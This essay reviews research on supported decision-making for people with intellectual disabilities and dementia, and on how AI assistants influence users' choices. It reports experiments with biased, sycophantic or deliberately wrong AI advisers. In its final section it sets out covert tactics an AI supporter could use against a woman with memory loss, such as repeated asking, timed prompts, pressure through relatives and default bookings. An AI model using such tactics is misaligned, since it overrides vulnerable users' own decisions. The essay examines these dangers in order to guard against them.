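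The most thorough description was in an unpublished master's thesis about people in British Columbia who had signed agreements giving a representative broad powers. More than 80% spoke to their representative at least several times a week, though about half had discussed health care only in general terms. The thesis did not follow any particular decision, and it is unclear whether the sample included anyone with an intellectual disability. Kohn and colleagues feared that well-meaning supporters might lead someone to a result just by how they framed the issue or how they talked, but they had no data on how often this happened. They also found little research on how well guardianship works, so the lack of evidence doesn't favour either side.

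Early pilot programmes gave insights into how to deliver support but little evidence about what supporters do. Bigby (2019), a disability researcher at La Trobe University, describes six Australian pilots from 2010 to 2015. Most participants had mild intellectual disabilities and already knew their supporters.

### Fifty-five pairs in Australia

Between December 2016 and May 2019, researchers testing a training framework from La Trobe interviewed 55 pairs of people in three Australian states about actual decisions, which ranged from what to wear to where to live. Each pair consisted of an adult with an intellectual disability and someone who knew them well and helped them decide, usually a parent. The researchers interviewed the two separately, before the supporter had received any training.

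The researchers coded the transcripts against the steps and principles of the framework, then added codes for themes the framework did not cover. Two of the new codes marked positive and negative treatment of a person's will and preferences, and the researchers merged these into two categories, empowerment and paternalism. They also compared what the two members of each pair had said. They refined the codes through discussion, so the study does not show how often observers working independently would have disagreed.

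The researchers found mostly ambiguous exchanges, which they called "mid-spectrum", although they had expected supporters to either respect a person's choice or override it. Outside pressures had often left the person with little choice.

Julia said she always gets a say, but "I don't really feel like it actually matters what I say". She had said she didn't want a job or voluntary work, and was told she had to take a course because she had to get a job. Many school leavers hear the same from their parents, so the pressure alone doesn't show that someone else made the decision. But Julia also said she has to join in with what everyone else is doing, even when she is too tired. Counting how often people asked for her opinion would give a very different impression from asking what happened when she said no.

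Jacob, who has epilepsy, had agreed to let surgeons implant a device that stimulates the vagus nerve to control his seizures. He had seen a video about the operation, and his supporter said they had told him it was his choice. Jacob agreed, saying, "Just by myself. It's my choice." The researchers at first took this as a very good example of empowerment. Then the interviewer asked what was good about having the device, and Jacob answered that he just had to wait a few days until it came. He also said the hospital had told him what they thought he should choose. The researchers came to think his case might be a paternalistic decision disguised as an empowering one.

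We can't tell from Jacob's answers whether he understood the device when he agreed to it but couldn't explain it to a stranger months later, or just wanted to get the operation over with. The choice blindness experiments are a reason not to rely on his statement that the choice was his, but a poor explanation afterwards doesn't prove that somebody else chose. An interviewer at the hospital could have asked him beforehand what he expected the device to change.

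When Jaxon was choosing a Barbie doll, his supporter, Alannah, told him he had ten dollars and showed him the dolls he could afford. She then steered him towards the ones with long hair, because he loves brushing and styling dolls' hair, and left him to think it over. Both steps framed his choice, but anyone with ten dollars faces the first limit, and the second comes from something Jaxon enjoys. The researchers suggest that narrowing can still be empowering if it leaves a meaningful choice between different options. By that test, the budget limit is easier to defend than the steer towards long hair, because Jaxon might have liked a short-haired doll with a horse. Little harm would follow if Alannah guessed wrong, and he could pick differently next time.

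Separate interviews sometimes produced two accounts of the same choice. Simon said he had wanted to go to Uluru, in central Australia, and his mother had said yes. A supporter, apparently his mother, said she had chosen the destination because it offered only a few activities, all of which he would love, so he wouldn't keep demanding something else. Both could be telling the truth, since Simon, like Huizi with his fish, may have formed a real wish to go after somebody else suggested it.

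In another exchange, Heath, who tends to give reasons he thinks other people will accept, was told by his supporter that he wasn't being honest. The supporter kept pushing until Heath said, "That's not how I want to live", then replied that this was fine and was all he had needed to say. A coder looking for pressure would find plenty here, but the exchange was probably not as bad as it looks, because the pressure led Heath to refuse and the supporter accepted his refusal.

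### Measuring participation instead

The researchers concluded that they could not objectively measure whether support was empowering. They had some confidence in their interpretations of everyday choices, such as which cooking class to join. For major decisions like Jacob's, their interpretations changed as they learned more, and they had no fixed standard for judging whether training had made a supporter less paternalistic. They proposed measuring how much the person takes part in decisions and how carefully supporters reflect on the help they give.

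This makes it less likely that an inspector could certify support as genuine by reading a transcript. It does not show that observers can never tell support from substitution, because a supporter can be paternalistic towards someone who still has the final say. Interviewers could ask each pair about their last disagreement and what happened afterwards. Julia's answer would be informative, but the question would help less with Jacob, who reported no disagreement.

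Participation is easier to observe than empowerment, but Julia already participates. Kohn and colleagues warned that judging support by its process alone could count a decision as a success even when the person thinks it has harmed them. But some people value taking part even when they don't get their way. Sarah, a 71-year-old with dementia whom Sinclair and colleagues interviewed, said she didn't mind if a decision went against her as long as people recognised that she was "still a person". Measuring participation would capture what matters to Sarah, but it would not show who made the decision.

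### Green shower gel or blue

Professionals' accounts of their own methods are just as hard to classify. For *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice*, Harding and Taşcıoğlu (2018) interviewed 15 people with intellectual disabilities, 6 supporters and 25 care professionals in England and Wales. Adrian, who managed care for people with brain injuries, described a client who wanted to shower but always put it off when staff asked him and argued if they insisted. So staff stood near the bathroom and, as he passed, asked whether he would like green shower gel or blue. He would say "blue" and go in.

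In another case, staff took a man with no verbal communication on holiday to the coast. He could not have chosen between pictures of five destinations, but staff knew that he loved walking and would sit at the edge of a waterfall or on a mountain looking at the view.

Harding and Taşcıoğlu accept that the first case involves manipulation and that the second looks more like a substituted decision. But they classify both as support, towards the substituted end of a continuum, because staff were following each man's will and preferences. That classification obscures a difference between the two cases. Adrian's client had said he wanted to shower, and the question about the gel helped him act on that decision. If he could still walk past the bathroom, staff had left him the final say. The second man had not decided anything about a holiday. Staff chose the coast for him, on good evidence about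 what he enjoys, and could check their choice by watching him when he got there.

Whether these cases count as support or substitution depends largely on details that the professionals supplied themselves. The interviewers did not hear from Adrian's client, and if he had never said he wanted to shower, the same question about gel would have been a trick to get him washed.

Even a plain "no" may need interpreting. The manager of a residential home described a man who answers "no" to every question that begins "do you want to", including whether he wants a drink. Staff learned to say "come on, let's" and name an activity, and he still refuses if he doesn't want to go. An inspector might hear only the new wording and think that staff had stopped asking him, or hear only the old wording and record his answers as free refusals even when he was thirsty.

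### Less help with harder decisions

Harding and Taşcıoğlu found people losing control of decisions because they had too little support, whereas critics worry about too much. Staff gave skilled help with food, clothes and outings, but gave less as decisions became more complicated. Frontline workers passed questions about investments, treatment and powers of attorney to managers or finance departments, and these often became best interests decisions. One manager said she wouldn't know how to make a will for herself.

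The disabled people in the study also found these decisions hard, but they wanted more help, not somebody else to take over. Gareth takes his personal assistant to the doctor to make sure he understands what medicine he is taking and how much. If he had to go alone and came out confused, a doctor might conclude that he couldn't decide about his medicine. More intensive support would keep the decision with people in his position.

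### Families unsure which they are doing

Sinclair and colleagues found that people with dementia and their relatives mostly wanted the person to stay involved for as long as possible. Relatives described techniques such as repeating information, simplifying it and asking again on another day. Vivian praised a friend who had used her husband's lucid periods to confirm three or four times what he wanted. She also thought he could still have made decisions with support for perhaps a year after doctors declared him not competent.

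Others were glad to hand decisions over. Nerium, who was 87, used to worry about getting things wrong, and said that her daughter had relieved her of a lot of responsibility. Vera's concern was that, if the disease changed how she talked, her guardians should carry out what "the real me" had wanted. Someone counting how often Nerium and Vera decide for themselves would record a loss, even though both women were saying how they wanted others to decide for them.

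Ruby, who was 67, feared that if she didn't more or less follow her supporters' suggestions, they might tell her to do what she wanted "and then they leave". Her fear shows why the right to disagree may be of little use, even though nobody in her account threatens her or removes her legal rights. As with Colin, an outsider could not tell whether she agreed or was afraid to argue.

Having relatives present may have affected what people felt able to say. In 21 of the 36 interviews, the person with dementia took part together with a relative, usually the main carer. Alarm at the idea of an outside supporter was particularly common when relatives were present. But two of the four people with dementia who were interviewed alone saw value in an independent third party, and one of them had watched his sister's children take over her decisions. Four people are too few to prove that a relative's presence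 changed the answers, but the contrast is a good reason to interview people separately, as the Australian researchers did.

Legal recognition of supported decision-making does not remove confusion about what it is. The Canadian Centre for Elder Law conducted interviews for the Law Commission of Ontario with experts in five jurisdictions, and with supporters and people with capacity difficulties in British Columbia. People liked having supported decision-making but said they did not really know how to use it well. Even some who were in such arrangements were unsure how it differed from substituted decision-making. The Law Commission of Ontario reports continuing concern that day-to-day decisions are in fact substituted, and says this is hard to monitor.

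The study illustrates the problem through the case of Li, a 70-year-old man whose capacity fluctuates after a brain injury. He wants to make most of his own decisions but also wants his son Alexander to be able to decide for him at times. Li doesn't know how he will tell when he is deciding and when Alexander is deciding for him, or whether the difference matters, but his bank manager has to know whose instructions to follow. Li's family and the bank eventually agree on practical limits for the account, which give the manager something to check even when nobody is sure how clearly Li is thinking.

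In the Law Commission of Ontario's *What is supported decision-making?*, a lawyer warns that giving official roles to a network of relatives could let them reinforce one another's caution and produce "substitute decision-making by another name". This warning and the concern about daily decisions come from people with experience of these arrangements, but neither measures how many decisions supporters had taken over.

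*A process of decision-making support* (Browning, Bigby and Douglas, 2020) examines how people with intellectual disabilities in Canada received support with their decisions. This and related studies suggest that how controlling or enabling supporters are depends on the decision, the setting, the relationship and the values of both people. If so, an official who approves a supporter after watching them discuss dinner with someone knows little about how the supporter would act if that person wanted to move out.

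### Training supporters

The legal scholar Terry Carney, whom Bigby quotes, argues that supported decision-making shifts attention from the capacity of the person receiving help to the capacity of those giving it. Training is the obvious way to improve supporters' capacity, and several programmes have tried it.

Eighteen parents from the wider Australian project attended a one-day course based on the La Trobe framework and then had up to six mentoring sessions. The framework's steps include getting to know the person, describing the decision, and understanding the person's preferences before considering constraints. Supporters are also expected to involve other people and review their own conduct.

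Several parents discovered that they had been deciding more for their children than they had noticed. Bernice realised that "virtually everything that Sally does has been decided by me", including that Sally should have a job. Margot saw that she had told her son the good things about a drama programme and only the bad things about another service he had enjoyed for three years. Kate said her son loved her so much that it was hard to separate her intentions from his.

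The parents said they now offered more choices and listened more carefully, and some thought their sons and daughters had become more confident. Kate set up a circle of people her son could consult apart from her. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody observed whether the families behaved as they said. The lead researcher also delivered some of the training and carried out the analysis. The results are good evidence that parents can learn to notice their influence, but weaker evidence that their children gained more control.

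Larger programmes have mostly measured the supporters too. Ninety-nine Australian disability workers completed an online course and reported better knowledge, confidence and attitudes. The gains lasted two months among those who answered the final survey, but only 36 did. *Supported Decision Making in South America* reports that families in a Peruvian pilot valued the training as a chance to learn and reflect. A Colombian pilot also trained disabled people, using a life-planning tool, so that they would not depend entirely on a supporter's new skills.

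The Queensland Public Trustee's *Considering human rights in decision making* describes an unexpected use of the La Trobe framework. The trustee's staff, who often have authority from a tribunal to make decisions for their customers, adapted the framework's steps for their own work, printed them on a mat and called the result "structured decision making". Customers probably benefit if staff ask what they want before considering constraints. But if substitutes and supporters can follow much the same steps, an observer can't tell them apart by the steps alone. The observer would also have to know about the tribunal's order, which lets the staff member go ahead even if the customer objects.

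None of this work provides the outcome evidence that Kohn and colleagues were looking for. *Decision making by people with intellectual disabilities*, a review of 33 articles published between 2000 and 2023, found that trusted relationships with relatives and staff were critical to people's decision-making, but also found many restrictions on their decisions. In a systematic review of everyday decisions, Casey and colleagues (2023) still called the subject "under-researched and ill-defined". To learn whether training gives people more control, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained supporters and record what each person wanted before the supporter got involved.

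### People whom interviewers could not ask

Most of these studies left out the people at the centre of the dispute. In the study of 55 Australian pairs, researchers accepted only adults who could use words and take part in an interview. All the disabled people in the English study had some speech and could consent to take part. Sinclair and colleagues recruited people with mild or moderate dementia and learned about those with severe impairments from their relatives. The participants had also volunteered, and supporters who have never wondered whether they decide too much for someone are unlikely to sign up for a study of that question. Supporters in general may therefore be more controlling than those interviewed.

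The study of trained parents covered sons and daughters with a wider range of disabilities, from mild to profound, but it relied entirely on what the parents said. Brett described how he had changed his daughter Heather's bedtime routine. He now offers her his hand, and if she doesn't get up, he waits a couple of minutes and tries again. Eventually she goes with him. He takes this to mean that she has her own timetable, which seems plausible, but she might also get up because he keeps offering his hand. An observer could learn more from an evening when Heather stays in her chair.

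Brett also began asking people who saw Heather without him. Her friend Bree, who attended the same day programme, said Heather "loved the bus, she hated the beach". Bree could be wrong, but she had no stake in the family's plans and did not know what answer Brett was hoping for. Staff could check what she said on the next outing by taking Heather on the bus to somewhere other than the beach.

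## What studies of AI assistance show about who decides

Researchers can set an AI assistant's opinions in advance and record every suggestion it makes to test how a helper's opinions influence people, which they couldn't do with Ellen and her sister. These experiments provide the clearest evidence that help can change what people say and think, but they did not focus on people with cognitive impairments. Disabled people appear mainly in interviews and other observational studies, where researchers have less control over what the AI does.

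### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text arguing for or against social media. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

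To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Reactive Writers* who had just done a similar task, playing back each person's session as they talked. They also analysed logs from 1,291 participants in the original experiment. In the interview sessions, suggestions appeared about two seconds after a writer stopped typing. Writers who had paused to think of their next point began reading the suggestion instead, and asked themselves whether they agreed with it. If they broadly agreed, they tended to keep it.

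People can agree with many sentences they would never have thought of. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because "they weren't wrong". In the logs, people who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly, so highlighting the accepted text would not show everything the AI had contributed. Part of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. But the researchers had chosen which side each assistant took, so the writers' existing opinions are unlikely to explain the overall shift.

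The writers generally felt in control. One who had drifted from a neutral position was comfortable with this because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". The writer could do so, but this only helped with sentences they disliked. Suppose Ellen types "I want to live" in a message to the housing officer, and the software offers "near my family". She likes being near her family, so she keeps the phrase, and the message never mentions her friend's flat. A few writers resisted the suggestions. One noticed how positive they were and decided not to use them, and another typed quickly so that none would appear.

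People may also approve a text they think misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but even when made aware of them, they still preferred the AI-assisted text.

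A supporter who reads a draft aloud and asks "Are you happy with this?" may therefore get a sincere yes to a message that doesn't sound like the person at all. When Röttger and colleagues used their data to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, the writers accepted the results less often. A further 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their writing more persuasive, when the AI distorted it more. Ellen might reasonably choose the polished version if it gets her the flat, but she would need to know that it sounds less like her.

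### Whether warnings help

A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 tested whether warning people about an AI's bias reduces its influence on them. Participants received biased suggestions for essays on subjects such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice. According to The Transmitter, most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, told Scientific American that "nothing helped", although the researchers had warned people about the bias before and after the task.

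Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI. In the first two, people who knew the AI's error rate or had read a general warning made fewer mistakes and followed its biased recommendations less. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions while it was helping them, but it made them less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone.

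A warning about bias can protect people from an AI's influence, but it can also make them less receptive to good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. It persuaded people less if they had read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

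These results may differ because people had to detect different things. An alert person can catch a wrong classification, but a biased suggestion about the death penalty may contain no errors to find. Most suggestions about where to live are like this. Even if software warned Ellen that it makes mistakes, she would see nothing wrong with the suggestion "near my family".

### Advice in conversation

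People can recognise advice as someone else's opinion more easily than they can a half-finished sentence, but they still have to judge how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some AI advisers to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

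The results depended on whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, a consistently right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't, the right AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

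Someone choosing where to live gets little of this feedback. Ellen can check what an AI tells her about the rent or the bus. But if it says she would be happier in the group home and she moves there, she will never find out how she would have liked the flat. On the other hand, listening to an adviser was sensible in the experiment, because the questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from. People usually know more about their own tastes than about physics puzzles, so an AI would probably sway them less often on where to live.

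An experiment about a personal choice found much less influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

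The AI seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It never openly challenged people, and it affirmed what they were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

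This tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, leaves a user's initial decision in place. That is reassuring if the first thing Ellen types is what she wants. If she types "I should stay at home" because her mother told her she should, an agreeable assistant will help her mother. Ellen probably wouldn't complain. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who thought their adviser agreed with them more also thought it less manipulative. According to The Transmitter, participants in other experiments called flattering models "objective" and "fair".

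Jones and colleagues told their advisers which answer to argue for, and Jakesch and colleagues set their assistant to favor one side, but ChatGPT was not told to favor any choice in the donation experiment. This difference may explain much of the contrast. If so, it matters a great deal who configures an AI supporter. For example, a housing provider with empty rooms in a group home could instruct one to recommend those rooms.

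In ordinary use, people often say they follow an AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing matters such as their health with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 75% said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the researchers asked two weeks later, and that the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The trial found no improvement in well-being. The 75% doesn't measure how many decisions the AI changed, because an agreeable adviser often recommends what someone was already going to do.

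It is hard to say what these numbers would be for people who need support to decide. Jones and colleagues' first experiment used 123 undergraduates, and the other samples came from the general public. Someone with an intellectual disability might find it harder to spot a slanted suggestion, or might have had years of practice at ignoring helpers. The tasks took minutes, but a supporter's influence can build up over decades. Several of the models are also out of date, including the GPT-3-based assistant that Bhat and colleagues used in their interviews. Newer models may be more persuasive, or better at setting out alternatives.

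### A speech aid trained on its user

People who type to speak have a practical reason to want AI suggestions, because they usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, while spoken conversation runs at 125 to 185. In assisted typing, a message-passing test can show that the facilitator is the author. Someone using a predictive speech aid picks every sentence alone, but authorship is still a difficulty because software wrote the sentences.

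*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher examines their own experience. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who lost his ability to speak as a teenager, saved everything he typed to other people for seven months, trained a language model on it, and used the model's suggestions in daily conversation for three months.

Even before the model existed, he avoided swearing and certain jokes because he knew he was recording his conversations. He then removed expressions that he didn't want the model to produce unprompted. The resulting model was "well-behaved" but based on only part of his personality. It captured his multicultural way of talking, but it sometimes suggested intimate details from his life when he was with the wrong people.

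Weinberg kept full authority, since he could reject any suggestion, and the words were in a sense his own. But a sentence based on what he used to say may not be what he wants to say now. Families face a larger version of this problem when a person with dementia no longer seems to hold their old values. Rejecting a suggestion also takes more work than accepting one. Someone with limited movement can accept a nearly right sentence with a tap, but correcting it may take a minute that the conversation doesn't allow. In earlier work, Weinberg and others had found that some users of speech aids would give up some authorship to reply in time.

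Weinberg helped design the system, reads fluently and has no cognitive impairment, so his experience is a poor guide to how someone who can't read the suggestions would fare. He has also found that a supplier can change a person's voice without asking. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026), he describes refining a synthetic voice until it reflected his Argentine background. Then its supplier, ElevenLabs, updated its model, and the voice began to switch accents mid-sentence.

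### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest observational study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. They looked for three problems a conversation could cause: false beliefs, judgments that don't reflect the user's own values, and actions that don't reflect those values.

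| Category | What could go wrong | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user outsources many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

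Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but under 1% of those about software.

Action distortion is closest to what critics of support have in mind. In typical cases, users asked what to say to a partner, received a complete script and apparently sent it unchanged. They had all the authority, because only they could send the message, but they contributed little of the content. Some people accept that arrangement knowingly, like an investor who lets a fund manager choose shares, and Sharma and colleagues note that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. But in about 50 cases, users who had sent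 messages the AI had drafted or coached said they regretted it, often because the words had not felt like their own.

Users' approval at the time was a poor sign that a decision was their own, as it was for the patient Thomas after his doctor's framing. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had actually made a judgment or taken an action against their own values. But they stayed above average when someone had come to believe something false, presumably because the person still believed it.

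The percentages for actual distortion are probably too low, because the classifiers saw one conversation at a time and someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot. The study covers one company's product, and about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

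The researchers also could not tell which users were disabled, which makes some of the categories hard to interpret. One summary of severe dependence describes people who say their brain can't hold structure alone and ask whether to shower or eat first. That would be alarming in most adults, but help deciding what to do first may be exactly the support needed by someone with a brain injury, like Adrian's client, who wanted a shower but kept putting it off. The researchers treat dependence as a risk factor rather than a harm in itself, but a company that tried to reduce it for everybody could take useful help away from disabled users.

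### Acting without being asked

In two smaller studies, people imagined AI with more initiative. Jung, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 18 people, 10 of them disabled, storyboards of four situations in online teamwork. In each situation, an AI tool helped colleagues support a disabled teammate. Participants liked tools that saved people from explaining their needs repeatedly or that pointed out a chance to help. They were less receptive when the AI acted without consent or might misrepresent what someone wanted.

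The distinction participants drew is largely about authority. A prompt that reminds a colleague to describe a slide leaves people to decide what to do. An AI that arranges help unprompted has already made that decision, and it may also have irreversibly revealed a disability that the person had chosen not to mention at work. However, participants were reacting to drawings. People may be more tolerant of a tool that saves them effort every day, or less tolerant once it has embarrassed them.

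The other study concerned decisions that people would be unable to make at the time. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had seen a life-limiting illness in their family or had one themselves. Each participant told a prototype based on GPT-4o about their preferences, then considered whether they would want resuscitation in five situations where their heart might stop. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing about what to do. The participants and the prototype agreed 86.7% of the time.

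That figure is hard to compare with the finding, cited by Sim and colleagues, that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes about a third of the time, because the two come from different tests. Most people would probably want resuscitation after a treatable infection, so a program that knew nothing about a participant might also get that case right. Even a perfect match would show only that the decision fitted the person. The participants could say when the prototype was wrong, which an unconscious patient can't do.

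The participants imagined that such a system could help them work out what they wanted, teach them about the choices, defend their wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy with a human signing off on its decisions. In the first role, it would be a supporter. As a proxy for someone unconscious, it would be answering the Hypothetical Question and would be a substitute. The system changes from supporter to substitute when the person can no longer correct it, even though the software and the stored preferences might be identical.

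### Decisions that move to the family

Only one of these studies focused on people with cognitive impairments. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered accounts of 45 people aged 60 or over who had encountered AI systems for health questions, memory training, daily routines or company. The impairment was mild for 22, moderate for 12 and severe for 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of the people directly and spoke to a doctor or relative about the other 14.

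Some of the systems helped people think. A woman of 70 said that before giving her the answer, her app asked whether and when she had eaten that day, and let her remember slowly. Others were designed to keep people safe by involving someone else. When a man of 60 with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a second person's face to confirm the change. Another man read advice that came with an instruction to show it to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do.

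The researchers saw a risk that users with mild impairment would act on the AI's advice without making the decision themselves. They call this an opportunity for over-reliance but did not measure how often it happened. The users complained more about the safeguards. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said a 67-year-old man whose system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. A 66-year-old woman said the accessibility features had become barriers because they forced her to involve other people in tasks she could once finish alone.

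These safeguards limited the AI's influence by giving relatives more power. The app with the face check let a family member veto a reminder even if no one foresaw serious harm. An Irish co-decision-maker, whom the person has to appoint, has less power to refuse. In effect, a software designer had decided who had legal authority over the man's reminders. No court had found him incapable of choosing when to be reminded, and nothing in his account suggests that he had agreed to the arrangement.

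The AI's advice often reached people with severe impairment only after someone else had interpreted it. A doctor explained that when a patient didn't understand some options, "we choose for him and then tell him what to do next". Another caregiver said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Carers were already making the decisions in these cases, so the AI had little chance to take them over from the patient. Calling the software a decision aid for the patient would hide the fact that carers were using it.

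Complaints became rarer as impairment grew more severe, but Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that the systems suited people with severe impairment better. These people used AI less often and expected less of it, and carers dealt with most of the difficulties. The accounts of all 11 came from doctors and relatives, not from the people themselves. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment could explain the change himself. He said he would once have been angry to receive such limited information, but now it was "just right for me". A caregiver said another person "just does whatever she's told" and didn't seem to find it troublesome, which is much weaker evidence than the man's own account that the arrangement suited the person.

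## What an AI supporter would have to do to stay a supporter

When one person helps another, the help can be judged by whether it is justified in the recipient's own terms, whether the recipient can actually refuse it, and whether they would still accept it if it were framed differently. But a hospital that wants to offer its patients an AI supporter needs requirements it can put in a contract and check without taking the developer's word.

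| What the AI must do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Base its help on values the person has stated or shown | Interview the person separately and compare the answers with the AI's record |
| Disclose what it recommends, and how it chose and ordered the options | Compare the conversation log with a full list of options and with the developer's instructions |
| Label its interpretations as interpretations | Take sentences in which the AI attributes a wish to the person, and trace each to something they said or did |
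| Act only on the person's decision | Match every booking, message and payment to an earlier decision |
| Keep decisions reversible where possible | Undo a sample of them and record how long it takes |
| Accept dismissal without reasons | Dismiss it in whatever way the person can, and see what keeps running |
| Answer to someone independent of the developer | Have that person obtain the logs and suspend the system without the developer's permission |

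A reviewer can also test whether the AI uses a person's values by replacing them with someone else's and asking the same question. If a woman who dreads surgery and a woman who would try anything get the same advice, and no option is plainly better for both, the AI is not using what either of them told it.

An AI's disclosure has to be short enough to use. It might say, "I left out two options that cost more than you have, and I think you should take the first one." Someone who loses track after three sentences would find that much more useful than a complete and accurate account of how the AI ranked forty facts.

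Being easy to dismiss is the requirement that a product is most likely to meet only on paper. Ellen could not easily dismiss a sister who also provided her meals and lifts. An AI that runs someone's reminders, messages and front door is hard to dismiss for the same reason. The person must be able to stop its advice about surgery while keeping the reminders, and to take their records to another supporter. Ždanovič and Kubeková (2024), in a report for a European association of disability services, warn that over-reliance on assistive technology can undermine independence, and recommend that services also build people's skills away from the technology. Those skills would make it easier to dismiss an AI.

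As with human supporters, these demands should rise with the stakes.

### Irene and the memory implant

Suppose that surgeons offer Irene a hypothetical implant that would help her brain store new memories. Irene is 61, and since a brain infection she has forgotten most conversations by the next day. She can understand what the implant does and weigh it up when she has notes in front of her. She is inclined to refuse because two earlier operations went badly and she doesn't want a third.

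Her AI supporter has processed every trial of the implant and reasons far better than she does. It also has a nurse's record, made before anyone mentioned surgery, of her saying that what she misses most is remembering her granddaughter Lily's visits. The AI concludes that she is making a mistake.

If the AI thinks Irene should have the implant, it may tell her so. It could say, "You told the nurse you wanted to remember Lily's visits. I think the implant is your best chance of that, and I recommend it. The main reason against it is the one you gave, that it means another operation." This recommends the implant for a reason Irene gave and doesn't hide the case for refusing. The AI may also correct her facts. If she believes that doctors could use the implant to read her thoughts, it should tell her that they couldn't, and then ask whether this changes her mind. It may ask how she would feel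 in five years if she had said no, as long as it also asks how she would feel if the operation went wrong.

Irene's poor memory makes repeated asking unusually dangerous. If the AI raises the implant every morning, she hears the case for it as if for the first time. Suppose she has a 5% chance of saying yes on any given morning. The chance that she refuses thirty mornings in a row is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one yes within a month is about 79%. If the AI stops asking once she says yes and reports that answer to the surgeon, it has chosen the outcome by choosing when to stop, even if every conversation was polite, accurate and balanced.

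Once Irene has refused, the AI should therefore raise the subject again only if something has changed, such as a new trial result, worsening memory, an approaching deadline for the operation or a question from her. Each time, it should begin by telling her that she has refused before, when, and why, in her own recorded words, so that she doesn't decide again without knowing she already has.

The AI could also take over Irene's decision in ways other than repetition. It could wait to raise the implant until the evening after she forgets Lily's birthday. It could tell her daughter how much the implant would help, knowing that the daughter will press her. It could make a "provisional" booking, so that Irene has to act to refuse. It could also add a reason of its own, such as how hard it will be to go on helping her, but Craigie's test of discursive control rules out that kind of influence. A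 reviewer with the log could find all of these, but could easily miss the timing without comparing the dates.

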